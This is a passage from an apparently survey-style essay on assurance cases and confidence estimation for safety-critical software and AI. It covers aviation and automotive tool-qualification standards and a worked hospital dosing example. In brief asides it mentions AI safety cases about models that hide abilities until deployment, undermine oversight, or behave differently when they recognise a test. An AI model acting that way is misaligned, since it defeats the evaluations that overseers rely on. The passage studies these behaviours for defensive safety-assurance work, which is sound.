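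Many practitioners share these doubts. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety cases or similar arguments. Thirteen had a negative opinion of numerical methods, one had a positive opinion, and the other five were unclear or had none. One participant imagined telling a regulator that the developer was 86% confident the system would not harm anyone, and then having to defend the mathematics. Others said a baseless number is worse than none, because people who trust numbers elsewhere in engineering will trust this one.

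The interviews show what practitioners think of these methods more than how well the methods work. Diemert and colleagues recruited participants from their own professional networks, and only two participants reported using a numerical method on a real system. One was the participant with the positive opinion, and the other's opinion was unclear.

The amount of work is a more concrete objection. Diemert and colleagues mention a safety case with about 500 nodes and a method that needs at least three figures per node, so somebody would have to choose some 1,500 numbers. All 19 participants relied on review instead, and 12 had also used defeaters. When one participant's organisation first searched for defeaters, it found about 25 problems that it had missed in earlier safety cases.

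### The reply from Assurance 2.0

Numbers play a smaller role in Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and assessing safety cases. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they argue that no single measurement can capture confidence. Before estimating probabilities, reviewers check that the argument is logically sound and that the developer has dealt with every defeater or accepted it as a negligible risk. They finish with a "sentencing statement" that explains how they understand the system and whether they would deploy it.

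Bloomfield and Rushby rely on this order in their reply to Graydon and Holloway. A hazard with very bad evidence, or a hazard list that nobody believes, would fail the logical check, so no calculation could hide it. The reply works for these extreme examples but is weaker when reviewers narrowly accept a claim that is only 70% likely to be true, because the logical check then treats that claim like any other. Bloomfield and Rushby expect such claims to be visible in the numbers, so reviewers must look at each figure, not only the total.

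They also changed their calculations. They had previously multiplied the confidence in all the subclaims or added up the doubts, and they no longer recommend either for general use. The right formula depends on how the subclaims relate. The table applies several formulas to three subclaims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%:

| How the subclaims support the main claim | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
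|---|---|---|
| Each removes doubts independently of the others | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |
| They remove the same doubts | Take the highest confidence | 90% |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the cases | Take the average | 85% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | Multiply the confidence | 61% |
| All must be true, and nobody knows how they are related | Add the doubts | 55% |

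The same three inputs give anything from 55% to 99.7%, so a reviewer should question the choice of formula before the inputs.

The average is easy to misuse. Suppose a developer is 99% confident in the dose claim for the lighter half of the patients and 80% confident for the heavier half. If each half of the claim is either true for everyone or false for everyone, the average, 89.5%, is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next patient's dose is within the limit. But the dose claim covers all patients and is false if either half is false, so confidence in it cannot exceed 80%.

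Another of the formulas is too pessimistic. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, tests give 95% confidence and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by 90%, their confidence that the two methods are independent and different enough, and get just under 90%, which is less than the tests give alone. But if the methods are not independent, the developer still has the tests, and Bloomfield and Rushby's own formula for overlapping evidence gives at least 95%. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities, 90% and 10%, gives about 99%.

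In these formulas, a successful check can only remove doubts, so they can't reproduce Littlewood and Wright's example, in which a successful proof creates a doubt about the specification. When subclaims are connected in complicated ways, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend building a Bayesian network for the particular case.

### A test on a frontier AI safety case

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a template for a safety case about cyber misuse. The template's top claim is that deploying an AI system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. The argument is that the system lacks the ability to cause such harm: it would not help attackers who use conventional methods, and it creates no risk of new kinds of attack.

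Under the older methods of multiplying confidence or adding doubts, a small fragment of a safety case with seven components needs about 99.3% confidence in each component to reach 95% overall. By the same multiplication, a safety case with 500 components would need about 99.99% for each. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such figures, especially for judgements about future events.

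Their estimates for the claim about taking the system offline within seven days were far lower: 48% for detecting a new type of attack, 81% for revising the safety case in time and 56% for shutting the system down. Adding the doubts leaves no confidence, while multiplying the estimates gives 22%. Bloomfield and Rushby revisited this example in 2025 and concluded that multiplication is exactly right here, because each estimate already assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

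The 22% figure is too rough to support a decision by itself, but the calculation shows what to improve. Even perfect detection would raise the figure only to 45%, so the developer also has to improve the emergency shutdown. Barrett and colleagues similarly found that making estimates can improve a safety case even when the final number is hard to defend.

To make the estimates less subjective, Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, consider one another's reasons and revise. They used language models in place of the experts, and they value this approach because it is reproducible and potentially more transparent than human judgement. Graydon and Holloway's warning about repeatable methods applies to it. Models with similar training may also make the same errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that an estimate is right.

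Barrett and colleagues leave open whether practical methods could reach the confidence that the most serious harms require. They recommend assessing confidence anyway, developing common guidelines and having outsiders search for defeaters. They also suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might do better than one long chain of reasoning, and that a developer could make a weaker claim and support it with more confidence.

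A formula that Bloomfield and Rushby give can help with that last choice:

overall risk = (chance the argument is right) × (risk if it is right) + (chance it is wrong) × (risk if it is wrong).

Suppose that if the hospital's argument about its language model is wrong, one answer in 1,000 is dangerous. The developer could claim a rate of dangerous answers of one in a million with 90% confidence, or one in 100,000 with 99% confidence. The overall risk is about one in 10,000 with the first claim and about one in 50,000 with the second, so the second is the better basis for a decision. The same applies to the supplier who hopes to claim a rate of one in a billion. If there is a 1% chance that its argument is wrong, and the risk in that case is also one in 1,000, the overall estimate can't fall below one in 100,000, however small the claimed rate.

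## What standards and published AI safety cases accept

The aircraft and car industries have accepted tool results as evidence for years while making little use of probabilities. Their rules depend mainly on which other checks a developer skips because of the tool and on what would happen if the tool were wrong.

### Proofs in aircraft software

Developers of airliner software follow the document DO-178C. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) counts 71 objectives in it for the most critical software. Developers normally meet these objectives through reviews, analyses and tests. A supplement, RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (DO-333, 2011), explains how proofs can replace some of those reviews, analyses and tests.

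Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, described the supplement in 2010, while its committee was still drafting it. Under the draft, an analysis counts as formal only if its method is sound. The developer has to do three things:

- show that the notation has a precise, mathematically defined meaning;
- justify the claim that the method is sound;
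- describe and justify every assumption, for example about the target computer or the range of the data.

The demand for soundness persisted after the draft. A text from Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, written after the supplement's release, mentions the demand and adds that most practising engineers don't understand soundness well.

The rule is strict because a proof can replace tests. In 2002 Airbus used a tool called Caveat to prove that software for the A380 met detailed requirements, and skipped the unit tests, which test small pieces of code separately (Military Embedded Systems reports that DO-333 documents this example). According to Brown and colleagues, a developer who does this must check that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, that no unused code remains, and that data doesn't flow between parts of the program in unintended ways.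 If the proof is about source code, the developer must also show that the compiled program keeps the proved property. Even then, testing remains mandatory and is the main way to verify the compiled program.

### Tools that might miss an error

A tool that implements a sound method can still be faulty, as the bugs in neural network verifiers showed. Aviation addresses this in a separate document, DO-330, on tool qualification, the process of showing that a tool is dependable enough for its job. According to the condition Lawford quotes in *Tools, Evidence, Arguments & Standards*, a tool needs qualification when the developer uses it to drop, shorten or automate a required activity and nobody verifies its output. The amount of work required depends on what an error in the tool could do, and the levels range from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5, the least.

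| What an error in the tool could do | Most critical software | Least critical software covered |
|---|---|---|
| Put a fault into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-4 |
| Miss a fault, when the developer has also skipped other work because of the result | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Miss a fault, with all other checks still in place | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

*DO-330/ED-215* (Pothon, 2013) explains why it matters whether other checks remain when a tool misses a fault. DO-178C relies on several layers of checking, so that one layer can catch what another has missed. A program that checks whether code follows the coding standard replaces only that check. But in Lawford's example, a developer uses a tool to prove that the code meets its detailed requirements and then skips the unit tests, which removes a second layer as well. For the most critical software, the developer then has to describe everything the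 tool does and verify that it does it. By a count that Lawford cites, this raises the number of objectives for the tool from 14 to 38.

The hospital could apply the same distinction to a proof of the order claim. A faulty proof checker removes only one layer of checking if the developer keeps all the tests, but the checker needs much closer scrutiny if the developer cancels them because Lean accepted the proof. The hospital can make both judgements without knowing the tool's error rate, which nobody has measured. But the scheme offers little to anyone with a heuristic estimate. Lawford sets aside the probabilistic feature of one tool on the grounds that DO-178C doesn't apply to it.

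Proof certificates can reduce the work of qualifying a verification tool. In a study for NASA from 2014 to 2016, Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa simulated the qualification of a model checker called Kind 2. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* reports that they also investigated whether a developer could qualify only the separate program that checks Kind 2's proof certificates. Lean's design uses the same idea, with its kernel as the checker.

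### Confidence levels for car software

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, classifies a tool by whether a malfunction could introduce an error into the vehicle or fail to detect one and, if so, by how confident the developer can be that someone would prevent or notice the malfunction. High confidence puts the tool at tool confidence level 1, which requires no qualification. Medium confidence puts it at level 2, and all other cases are level 3. This summary follows Lawford, who quotes the edition before the 2018 revision.

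A false verification gives no sign that anything is wrong, so the verifier for the hospital's dose network would start at level 3. It could drop to level 1 if a separate program checked its certificates. Tests on copies of the network with planted counterexamples might justify level 2, since they reveal gross errors but not subtle ones.

A second tool adds less to this confidence when both tools depend on the same component. Lawford notes that, read literally, both ISO 26262 and DO-330 seem to exempt two tools from qualification if they check each other's output. In one of Lawford's examples, a toolbox sends each table of requirements to two different provers, which check each other. The toolbox still needs qualification because a fault in it would affect the results of both. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT have the same problem because they share a library. In aviation, according to Pothon, a developer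 who uses two dissimilar tools must still determine whether each needs qualification and at what level.

For AI in vehicles, the main addition is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), a preliminary kind of standard. It helps each project build its own assurance argument rather than giving detailed requirements for reaching an acceptable level of risk, because the uses of AI vary too widely and the technology changes too fast. One chapter covers confidence in the software that developers use to train and check AI models, and Validas, a company that sells tool qualification, says that the confidence levels of ISO 26262 apply to these tools too. But ISO's scope statement excludes specific guidelines for tools that themselves use AI. This exclusion matters little for an AI prover if a kernel checks its proofs, but it matters a great deal for a language model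 that judges whether another model's answers are dangerous.

An appendix to the draft that ISO circulated in August 2024 illustrates "assurance claim points", which are places in an argument where the writer attaches reasons for trusting an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. A side-claim about a verifier's soundness would fit at one of these points.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through a stop-sign detection example. One requirement is that the system detect the signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. Hawkins tests this with DeepCert, a method that supplies both test results and formal verification. The chosen model kept the required accuracy score of 0.9 until artificial haze in the images reached a strength of 0.5. Hawkins uses this result only for the robustness requirement, and suggests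 that the vehicle's designers might have to restrict the system to a certain level of fog. The weak point is the assumption that results for artificial haze hold for real fog, which no verifier can check. The score is an average over many images, so it presumably comes from the tests, and a reviewer would want to know separately what DeepCert had proved.

ISO/PAS 8800 helps less with language models. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) builds a safety argument about a language model that delays a vehicle's steering, and finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and a related standard incomplete. It adds that companies that build such a model into a vehicle may have legal duties under the European Union's AI Act, even though they have no access to the model's internal characteristics.

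### An argument around the tool's output

Safety cases often cite only a formal tool's verdict. Denney and Pai, in *Evidence Arguments for Using Formal Methods in Software Certification*, call this "black-box evidence". From the verdict alone, a reader can't tell whether to trust the tool or whether the result suits the claim.

Working at NASA's Ames Research Center, they built software that turns a tool's output into an argument and inserts it in the safety case below the claim. Their example is the autopilot of an unmanned aircraft called Swift. The claim is that the program correctly computes the setting for the ailerons, the surfaces on the wings that make an aircraft roll, during descent. The argument has these steps:

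1. The developer translates the claim into the formal language of AutoCert, a tool that analyses source code. The translation appears in the argument, so a reviewer can compare the two versions.
2. AutoCert works out what must hold at particular places in the code, and reduces this to small logical statements.
3. A theorem prover proves each statement, and the argument links to every proof.
4. If AutoCert can't break a requirement down, the argument calls for a person to inspect the code.

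AutoCert's output also lists the axioms the proofs rely on. The developer may assume an axiom is true, inspect it, or test it against a working model, and a reviewer can see which of these the developer did.

For the dose claim, such an argument would show the split of patients at 95 kilograms, the two bounds of 9.6 and 9.9 milligrams, and the rounding assumptions. A reviewer would notice if the ranges were narrower than those in the claim, but could miss a bug in the tool, because the tool also produces the argument. For example, two verifiers computed wrong bounds for pooling layers, and in such an argument those bounds would have looked as tidy as correct ones. The approach therefore works best with certificates that another program can check.

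### AI safety cases from 2024 to 2026

Safety cases for the most capable AI models can rarely draw on the output of a formal verification tool. Britain's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and its researchers have since published templates and sketches. One of these, the cyber misuse template that Barrett and colleagues assessed with Assurance 2.0, relies mainly on evaluations of what the model can do. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the models' opacity, which means that evidence about their behaviour has to come from observation rather than analytic proof.

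Feakins and colleagues found a gap in the same template. The template supports the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence, but gives no argument for why that evidence is enough. This is also black-box evidence, except that it comes from an evaluation instead of a prover.

Another sketch from the institute is about AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing harm even if it tries to. Anthropic and others have written preliminary safety cases about models that hide abilities until deployment or undermine oversight. For general-purpose models of this kind, Habli and colleagues name evaluations, independent audits and red-teaming as the evidence.

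OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines concern training runs, which partly addresses the complaint that AI safety cases concentrate on deployment. Feakins and colleagues would probably still object to a separate document about training, since they criticise an earlier proposal for a "pretraining safety case" for dividing stages of development that depend on one another.

Lee and colleagues do include formal methods among their seven families of evidence. The others are empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven and model-based evidence, and data from operation. Their template sets quality criteria meant to make evidence robust, traceable and sufficient. For the dose network, a robust verdict would still hold under small changes in the assumptions, such as a different order of additions. A traceable verdict would name the exact network file, the property and the verifier's version, and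 a sufficient one would cover every patient in the claim. Lee and colleagues also warn that the company behind a model may update it without the user's control, in which case the hospital's evidence about the old version no longer applies.

| Safety case or template | Main evidence | Formal results | Treatment of doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute's cyber template | Evaluations of the model's abilities | None | Barrett and colleagues later added defeaters and confidence estimates |
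| Habli and colleagues, for general-purpose models | Evaluations, audits and red-teaming | None named | Links between technical claims and hazards let others challenge them |
| Lee and colleagues | Seven families | One of the seven | Quality criteria for evidence |
| Hawkins, for stop signs | Tests and formal verification | Yes, for robustness to haze | The developer reports known weaknesses to the vehicle's safety team |

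Hawkins's sign detector and the dose network come closest to a formal guarantee among the AI systems in this survey. Both have a narrow task and a requirement that can be stated in numbers.

### Only sound results may count

DO-333 is the closest thing to an official statement of this view. The best argument for the view is that a proof is allowed to replace tests only because it covers every case, and a method that sometimes approves false claims can't guarantee that coverage.

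Soundness also protects against selective reporting. Take the illustrative verifier that passes 60% of true claims and 1% of false ones. Suppose the developer runs it with ten different settings and reports only a run that returned "verified". If the runs err independently, the chance that at least one of them passes a false claim is

1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 9.6%.

At least one run will almost certainly pass a true claim, so the likelihood ratio falls from 60 to about 10. With a sound verifier, the developer can try a thousand settings and report the one that worked, because any property proved under any setting is true.

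In aviation, the rule only limits what a developer may call formal analysis. Developers must still run tests, which are not sound, and they may submit results from ordinary code checkers that might miss an error. A rule that admitted only sound results would be stricter than the rules for airliners, and it would leave the hospital without any evidence about its language model, the part of the assistant that is hardest to predict.

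### Any result may count if its errors are argued over

Every verification tool depends on a compiler, a computer and a specification, so even a proof may contain errors. It seems better to record these possible errors than to accept or reject results based on the method's name. Denney and Pai's method and Assurance 2.0 take this approach, and ISO/PAS 8800 leans toward it by leaving each project to make its own argument.

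Developers can list only the errors they know about. For the verifier that reported only its last check, the list of error modes would have omitted the bug until someone found it. This limitation is no reason to prefer the sound-only rule, because that verifier was supposed to be sound.

The worry about one-sided evidence is more serious. People asked to argue that a system is safe tend to look for reasons to think so. Habli and colleagues recall the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. The review that followed highlighted how a safety case can decay into paperwork that does little for safety. They also cite critics, including the engineer Nancy Leveson, who find little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and they concede that industries adopt them mainly because they look sensible.

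Rushby sees two basic problems in evaluating safety cases. One is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The other is the lack of a generally agreed way to assess an argument whose steps are only probable. The two problems make each other worse, because a biased reviewer has more room to be generous when there is no agreed test of an argument's strength.

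Some researchers propose that reviewers read a "risk case", which sets out why the system may be dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. That history doesn't show that using both would fail. A search for defeaters serves a similar purpose within the safety case itself, if someone other than the author carries it out.

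The developer can also make selective reporting harder by listing every run of every tool, including those that returned "unknown" or timed out. A reviewer who sees that an unsound verifier returned "verified" in only one of ten runs can then discount that result.

### Results may guide engineering but not justify release

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, goes further. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Neither his view nor Feakins and colleagues' objection to clean searches amounts to a ban on using tool results in a release decision, but together they suggest one. Developers would use imperfect tools to find faults and fix them, but would give no credit for a clean result.

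DO-330 already allows a developer to run an unqualified bug finder without permission if they still perform every required check, because the bug finder hasn't replaced any of those checks. The argument for extending this to AI is that a counterexample is just as valuable however the developer found it, but a clean result is less valuable once the developer has adjusted the system to get one.

Aviation regulators can be strict because 71 objectives remain when they ignore the bug finder. The hospital has no comparable list for a language model. If it can't count random tests, it must either refuse every language model or decide without evidence, and pressure to save staff time may well lead it to do the latter. A ban on counting such tests also can't apply to unfavorable results. OpenAI was right to let its tests of GPT-6.1 Astra stop a release, even though the tests were imperfect.

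Arguing over the errors is therefore the only answer that can handle all three parts of the hospital's assistant, but it needs two rules from the other answers. First, an unsound result shouldn't allow the developer to drop another check. Second, if the developer trained or repeatedly adjusted the system until it passed a particular check, that check has become an engineering tool, and the release decision needs evidence from a different check.

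### The hospital's claims as an argument

The hospital's developer can now write down what each result supports. The fragment below concerns one fixed version of the assistant. Its top claim is that this version is acceptably unlikely to cause a patient on the adult wards to receive more than 10 milligrams.

**Dose claim.** For every patient within the stated ranges, the network proposes at most 10 milligrams.

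- *Result:* The verifier returned "verified", with upper bounds of 9.6 milligrams for patients up to 95 kilograms and 9.9 for heavier ones.
- *The step also needs:* The installed file is the one the verifier examined. Ordinary code rejects patients outside the ranges. Rounding on the ward's computer changes a dose by less than 0.1 milligrams. The verifier passed none of the copies with a hidden 14-milligram patient.

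**Order claim.** Whatever orders arrive, and in whatever sequence, the program never passes on a dose above 10 milligrams.

- *Result:* A bounded check of a single message, starting from each of the program's five modes, found no violation. The program rejects messages over 16 bytes, and the unwinding assertion held.
- *The step also needs:* The program remembers nothing between orders except its mode, so that checking one message from every mode covers all sequences. The compiled program behaves like the source code.

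**Repeat claim.** No patient receives the same order twice.

- *Result:* None yet.

The **advice claim** is that fewer than one in 100,000 of the language model's answers to staff recommend exceeding the limit or explain how to get round it.

- *Result:* A judge found no dangerous answer among 320,000 replies to randomly chosen questions from staff at several hospitals. The judge also caught all 60 dangerous answers that the developer had slipped in.
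- *The step also needs:* Staff on these wards ask similar questions. The model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test. The dangerous answers that the developer slipped in are no easier to spot than real ones.

**Attack claim.** Someone with less time and access than the red team will probably not obtain dangerous advice.

- *Result:* Eight testers found no way to do so in 400 hours, after finding 18 of 20 faults planted in a copy.
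- *The step also needs:* The planted faults resemble the real ones, and the testers tried the kinds of attack that outsiders would use.

The figures for the advice claim leave little to spare. By the rule of three, catching all 60 planted answers puts the judge's miss rate below 5%. The upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers is then

3 / (320,000 × 0.95) ≈ 1 in 101,000.

Each of the two bounds has 95% confidence, so the developer can claim at least 90% confidence in the combination. The red team's work adds nothing to this figure. The fragment omits the supplier's estimate of less than one lethal recommendation in a billion answers. The developer can keep it as a comment, but no claim should depend on it until someone has tested the estimator on models with known failure rates.

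The fragment doesn't yet support its top claim, because nothing in it rules out a double dose. The developer could add code that recognises repeated orders and check that code too. Until then, the hospital could have a pharmacist approve any second order for the same patient, and replace the missing result with a record of how reliably the pharmacist catches duplicates.
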